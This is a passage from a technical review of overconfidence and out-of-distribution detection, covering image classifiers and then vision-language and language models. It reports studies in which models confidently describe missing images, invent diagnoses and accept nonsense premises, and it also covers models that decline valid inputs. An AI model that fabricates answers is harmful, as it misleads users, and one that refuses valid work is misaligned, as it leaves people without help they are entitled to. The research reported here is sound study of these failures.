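where every w is positive. As the features grow, this logit eventually exceeds all the others. For example, suppose a network has one feature, the top class has a logit of 3φ, and the extra class has 0.1φ² − 5. At φ = 10 the logits are 30 and 5, so the ordinary class wins easily. At φ = 40 they are 120 and 155, and the network rejects the input with near certainty.

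Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class's probability can approach 100% as an input is scaled up. If a ReLU network meets a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, then scaling up almost any input eventually gives the extra class the highest probability. The squares don't help with inputs whose features are ordinary in size, so Rashid and colleagues also train the extra class on the 300,000 random images.

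The table shows how many unfamiliar images CIFAR-10 networks accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The distant inputs are random noise multiplied by 10,000. The other column averages over six collections, two of which are also noise.

| Method | Distant noise accepted | Six collections, average accepted |
|---|---|---|
| standard training | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| outlier exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% |
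| ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| bell curves fitted to the features | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| extra class with squared features | 0.0% | 6.0% |

Outlier exposure removed most of the errors on the six collections but none of those on distant noise. The ordinary extra class was unpredictable on distant noise. It accepted 20% on average, with a standard error of 20 points over five runs, which would happen if one run accepted everything and the other four accepted nothing. Bell curves fitted to the features rejected all the distant noise but did much worse on the six collections. Squaring the features worked well on both the six collections and distant noise.

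The guarantee does not cover images found by search, whose pixels stay within the valid range and whose features need not be large. Rashid and colleagues leave training on adversarial examples to future work. A classifier with an extra class can also reject too much, since a blurred photograph of a dog may look more like the outliers than a clean training photograph does.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that confidence stays below some level throughout a whole region, so no search of that region can find an exception. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a classifier with two density models, one for familiar inputs and one for outliers. Each density model is a mixture of bell curves. If the two groups are weighted equally, the probability of class k is

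(p_in(x) q_k(x) + p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)),

where q_k is the network's own output. This has the same form as the best possible output under outlier exposure, but here it is part of the model instead of something that the network has to learn.

The certificate follows because q_k cannot exceed 1. If r is the largest value of p_in/p_out in a region, confidence there is at most (r + 1/K)/(r + 1). With ten classes and r = 0.01, this limit is 10.9%, whatever the network outputs. If the outlier model has the wider bell curves, the ratio approaches zero far from the data, so the probability of every class approaches 10%.

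In Tang and colleagues' comparison, a CIFAR-10 version of this model trained with noise as its outliers had an average confidence of only 10.0% on searched noise, but 72.5% on house numbers and 76.0% on CIFAR-100. The mixtures describe pixels, and the pixels in photographs of unfamiliar objects are probably too similar to those in CIFAR-10 photographs for the bound to be useful. The method can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the version trained with noise misclassified 50.7% of the test images, compared with 23.0% for standard training, although a version trained with real outliers misclassified only 23.8%.

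In 2020, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced another approach, which needs no density model. They follow a range of possible values for every pixel through the network, layer by layer, to calculate an upper limit on the confidence. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Training then lowers the limit on confidence around outlier images. The ranges can widen at every layer because the calculation ignores how units depend on each other, so the proven limit may be much higher than the true maximum.

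### Energy and feature distance

A detector can also leave a trained network unchanged and replace softmax confidence with another score. The energy score is ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), with the sign chosen so that familiar inputs score higher. It keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of −98, −99 and −100, 66.5%, but the first set has an energy score of 2.4 and the second −97.6.

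The energy score fails if a rubbish input has large logits. In a ReLU network, a logit that rises along a ray also raises the energy score, so a distant input can score as more familiar than any photograph. Rashid and colleagues tested networks fine-tuned to give familiar images and outliers different energies. The CIFAR-10 version accepted 100% of the distant noise inputs.

Feature-distance scores avoid this problem when large logits come from large features, because sufficiently large features are far from every class centre. The Mahalanobis method, for example, fits a bell curve to each class's features and measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class centre, giving more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. These scores still fail when the features of an input that belongs to no class overlap with those of a real class.

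Suhail and colleagues compared several scores on the unfamiliar images that their classifier had failed to put in its rubbish class. The table shows how many of these images each score accepted at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | house numbers | 22.5% | 0.04% |
| SVHN | MNIST digits | 99.1% | 4.7% |
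| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 20.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 57.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 67.1% | 94.5% |

These are images that an earlier check missed, so both scores would probably do better on complete collections. Even so, the better score changes from row to row, so someone choosing between the two would need to know which unfamiliar images to expect.

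### Benchmarks

These differences make it easy to find a test on which a new method looks good. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) aims to make comparisons fairer, and tests nearly 40 methods and combinations of them on ImageNet. It also includes full-spectrum detection, in which the classifier must accept altered images of its own classes while rejecting new classes. This penalises a detector for rejecting a photograph of a dog merely because it is blurred.

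Test sets can also be contaminated with images from the classifier's own classes. Suppose these make up a fifth of the supposedly unfamiliar images. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would accept 95% of that fifth, or 19% of the test set, and the benchmark would count them all as errors. A worse detector that rejected more of them would score better. The receipts in the document dataset's budget category could distort results in the same way.

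Checking images by hand removes this problem. The detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested still accepted more than half of the hand-checked images, but those images were unusually hard.

### When detection can be learned

There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels. Even 80 million training outliers cover almost none of them, so a classifier's output on the rest depends on how it generalises from those outliers.

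More training data can't always teach a detector which inputs to reject. Suppose that familiar measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the inputs a detector will receive are unfamiliar. In one case, the unfamiliar inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best detector rejects everything in that range, including a tenth of the familiar inputs, so its overall error is 5%. In another case, the unfamiliar inputs all lie above 1. The best detector then accepts everything up to 1 and makes no errors, but in the first case it would accept every unfamiliar input and have an error of 50%. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so no amount of them can determine which detector to use.

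Fang, Li and Liu (2024) use the theory of probably approximately correct learning to study the general problem. In this theory, detection is learnable if an algorithm with enough data will, with high probability, come close to the best possible detector. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* gives a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and proves that learning is impossible in several settings. It also notes that some of the assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice. In the example, ruling out the first world would be enough, because the detector could then safely accept everything between 0 and 1.

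Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more positive results by weakening the requirement for learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single sample size that is enough for every distribution under consideration. Non-uniform learnability lets the necessary sample size depend on the distribution, which makes it possible to learn several problems that are not uniformly learnable. However, a developer who doesn't know the distribution can't tell in advance how much data will be enough.

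## Language and vision-language models given nonsense

A digit classifier needs an extra class or a separate detector to reject static, but a language model can write that its input makes no sense. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A vision-language model works the same way but also accepts images.

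"Confidence" can mean several things for such a model. The closest to a classifier's confidence is the probability of a single token, such as the "B" that answers a multiple-choice question. In longer answers, the probability also depends on the wording. If a model gives 50% to "Paris" and 45% to "It's Paris", its total probability for the city is 95%. A user can also ask for a percentage, which the model writes as text like any other output. Many researchers count a model as confident if it answers without expressing doubt.

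A high token probability on a nonsense input isn't necessarily a failure. A model shown static could give 99% probability to the words "This image is only noise" and be right. Most experiments with nonsense therefore judge what the model wrote. The inputs also differ from those given to classifiers, and may be questions about an image that nobody attached or questions with a meaningless premise. Feng and colleagues produced early examples by using input reduction to shorten questions to one word.

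### Answers about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use "mirage" to mean a description, given without any sign of doubt, of an image that the user never supplied. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates. They sent these to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with no image and no warning that one was missing. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty, and counted every other response as a mirage. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

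The answers were often very specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted ninety-eight people in a crowd.

The mirage rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, whereas a classifier's output on static depends only on the static. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat interfaces than in the programming interfaces, but stating that the message had one attachment removed most of that difference.

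In a medical test, Asadi and colleagues also falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached. They asked it 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image. Gemini diagnosed diseases more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer, combined, and its common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could create the same situation.

### Correct answers without the image

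Mirage answers can also be correct. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. This ratio isn't corrected for lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without them, a ratio of 71%. If random guessing scores 20%, the model kept only 57% of its advantage over guessing. The prompt also required the model to select exactly one answer, which left it little more room to decline than a digit classifier has.

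They also state that in every case the models' score without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Counts from another experiment in the same paper don't fit this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 37 percentage points.

Still, a model can guess many answers from the questions alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every vision-language model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with the image classifiers that needed only 50 scattered pixels, high confidence in an answer given without the X-ray may be justified within the benchmark, even though the model invents the accompanying description of the lungs.

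GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when it was told the image had been removed and was asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly. But GPT-5.1 was also asked for a reason when it was told to guess, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism.

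In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour when the image is present. They also ran each question without the image, and labelled the original response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words and "non-mirage-like" if it said it couldn't tell. They rephrased each question four times and found pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict the labels.

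On radiology questions, a linear probe was right 75% of the time for a model with 2 billion parameters and 72% for one with 32 billion, where guessing would give 50%. Probes based on the difference between the two members of each pair reached 97% and 96%. On a benchmark of college-level questions, the two kinds of probe reached only 58% and 79% for the larger model. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages come from false visual content inside the model and others from the text alone, and that radiology questions, whose text offers few clues, mostly produce the first kind. They leave a causal test to future work. Their labels also don't show that a model ignored its image, because it could have used the image and still given the answer it would have given without it.

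### Confidence when the image is missing

Token probabilities allow a closer comparison with classifiers. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA, a vision-language model built by training the language model Vicuna on images. They measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

| Model and input | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
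|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with the photograph | about photographs | 88.3% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA with a written description instead | about photographs | 72.3% | 25.4% |
| LLaVA with an image generated from the description | about photographs | 84.4% | 14.9% |
| LLaVA with text only | exam questions | 39.8% | 42.0% |
| Vicuna with text only | exam questions | 53.9% | 20.1% |

Replacing the photograph with a description made LLaVA badly overconfident. Giving it an image generated from that description removed much of the overconfidence, although the image generator had no access to the photograph. The overconfidence therefore can't be due only to information lost in the description, and Kim and colleagues conclude that LLaVA needs some visual input for its confidence to be reliable.

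That conclusion fits the exam questions less well. They need no image, and adding a generated one reduced the ECE only from 42.0% to 39.5%. LLaVA's visual training had also changed Vicuna's weights, which may have made the model worse at exams with or without an image. Kim and colleagues then used 2,000 exam questions with their answers to train a small module that supplied the missing image features from the text. The ECE fell to 3.7% and accuracy rose to 62.2%. That accuracy is well above Vicuna's own, so the module had probably also learned something about the exams. All these questions had correct answers, so the results concern calibration on an unfamiliar kind of input rather than confidence about nonsense inputs.

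Models also underestimate how much a missing input matters. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten vision-language models part of the evidence for a question, asked what they would answer with all of it, and then supplied the rest. In one task, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary or its poster. Adding the other input changed a median of 70.1% of the answers, but the median rate the models had predicted was below 10%.

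Part of this gap comes from the prompt, which included a line allowing the models to repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that line for two models, the median predicted change rose from 10.3% to 32.0%.

### Detecting mirages and training models to decline

A separate detector can catch many mirages. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on relevant, unrelated, blank and noisy images, and measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. They then used CLIP to check whether each image matched its question, which cut the rate to 7.5%. An image made to match many captions at once, like those of Freiberger and colleagues, might pass this check.

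Models can also be trained to decline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that the usual training loss never covers the response to an invalid image. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out the same gap in the training of image classifiers. Added training on invalid images reduced mirage rates across ten base models from 45–88% to 3–18%.

The models stopped giving mirage answers to blank images. The remaining mirages involved real images of the right kind but not the ones in question, such as another patient's scan. Outlier exposure has a similar weakness with unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. The models also began to decline some valid images. The improvement is consistent with the idea that the models gave mirage answers because their training loss did not cover such inputs, but teaching the right response would probably help whatever the original cause.

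### Nonsense questions

Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2*, published on GitHub under the name petergpt, has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that sound expert but make no sense. One of them, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. This question arguably has a correct answer, "none", so it is less clearly nonsense than static is.

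Three language models grade each response, giving 2 points for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 for partly challenging it and 0 for accepting the nonsense. The score is the average. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that the graders agree about 80% of the time. In May 2026, Gostev added results for the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On the 55 questions of the first version, it clearly rejected 8 and accepted 27.

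According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted at least half of the nonsense prompts until the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, new Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis of 8,000 responses, argues that the benchmark's scores mix up recognising nonsense with refusing to work with it. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then invented a way to measure it, and all three graders gave the response 0. A keyword search found clear recognition in about 6% of the responses that scored 0. The critique accepts that 0 may still be the right score if the aim is to protect users, who could leave with a worthless method whether or not the model recognised the nonsense.

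The graders are another weak point. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.664, just below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The GPT grader scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two graders did.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark has no sensible questions as a control, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. A rise in the score could therefore come from recognising nonsense better or from rejecting more questions of all kinds. To tell these apart, researchers would need to add sensible questions that sound equally strange and count how many each model wrongly rejects.

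### Unanswerable questions

A question can make sense and still have no answer that a model could know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. A question with missing information might ask how many apples Tom has left without saying how many he started with. Many of the datasets also contain answerable questions, so the benchmark can detect a model that declines to answer too often.

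Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training models to reason at length before answering made them 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is most common.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence from BullshitBench is more mixed. The critique compared 25 models at different levels of reasoning. More reasoning raised the scores of 8 models, lowered those of 11 and made no significant difference to the other 6. Some of the decline may come from the grading, since reasoning made many models write longer answers, and the graders penalise a response when its answer outweighs its objection.

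### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most benchmarks reward guessing. A correct answer usually earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always answers will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declines.

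They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a threshold of t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.8 the penalty is 4, and a guess with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average, so the model should decline. Kang and colleagues used the same scores to train image classifiers to abstain.

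The arithmetic shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing in large language models it causes. A direct test would train the same model under both scoring rules. The argument also applies less directly to nonsense questions, which have no correct answer. Guessing on them scores no points, so the incentive matters only if a habit of answering difficult questions carries over to meaningless ones. The same reservation applies to the reasoning models in AbstentionBench, whose training often rewards correct final answers.

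### Calibration before and after post-training

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, using the likelihood loss. Developers then post-train it, often with reinforcement learning, to give responses that people prefer or that earn some other reward. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the model's ECE on a set of multiple-choice exam questions was 0.7% before post-training and 7.4% after.

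Overfitting the likelihood loss explains much of the overconfidence in older image classifiers, but it is an unlikely cause here, because the model was well calibrated after the stage that relies most heavily on that loss. Kalai and colleagues give much the same explanation for this good calibration as Błasiok and colleagues, which is that training should already have made any simple adjustment that lowers the loss. Training with a reward for preferred answers does not guarantee good calibration in this way.

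The effect may still resemble the one in image classifiers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature adjustment largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human preferences.

The confidence percentages that models state also seem to become less reliable after post-training. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, cite earlier work in which models trained on human preferences were often more overconfident than their pretrained versions. All of this evidence comes from questions that have correct answers, so it doesn't show that post-training makes models more likely to accept nonsense.

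### Where stated confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues traced stated confidence to particular parts of two small post-trained models, one Qwen and one Llama. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the conversation unchanged and asked for the confidence again. They focused on cases where the correct answer made the confidence drop sharply, and looked for the components responsible.

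A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Each model has more than 500,000 connections between components, and cutting the 3,000 most important connections removed 74–79% of this preference. Largely the same components mattered on different sets of questions, and they responded to the answer the model had given, whether or not it was correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components may make the models highly confident by default.

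They then shifted the activity of the top ten components away from the overconfident direction. On questions about facts from Wikipedia, the Qwen model's ECE fell from 49.2% to 11.1%, and the Llama model's fell from 57.0% to 2.0%.

An ECE of 2.0% doesn't show that the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 20% confidence in every answer and gets 20% of them right has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. The Llama model's Brier score at that setting was 0.161. A slightly weaker shift gave a worse ECE, 6.3%, but a better Brier score, 0.146, so it probably preserved more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

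Both models had been post-trained, so the experiment can't show whether post-training created these components. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training.

### The linear explanation

None of these results by itself supports the linear explanation of high confidence, although some of the studies use the word "linear". Ben-Levi and colleagues found that a weighted sum of a model's activations can predict whether a response is mirage-like. Zhao and colleagues changed stated confidence by moving activations along a straight line. Neither study moved the input, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues explain high confidence by how the output changes as the input moves in some direction.

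When the image is missing, the model still receives an ordinary text question like many in its training data, so the input isn't far from that data in the way that scaled-up static is. Text can't be scaled up either, because it consists of tokens from a fixed list. Many language models normalise their features just before the last layer, so Hein and colleagues' theorem about confidence far from the data doesn't apply to them.

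An image input would allow a fairer test. One could start with static that a vision-language model correctly labels as noise, change its pixels along the gradient until the model gives a confident description of some object, and measure how much the image has to change and how straight its path through pixel space is.
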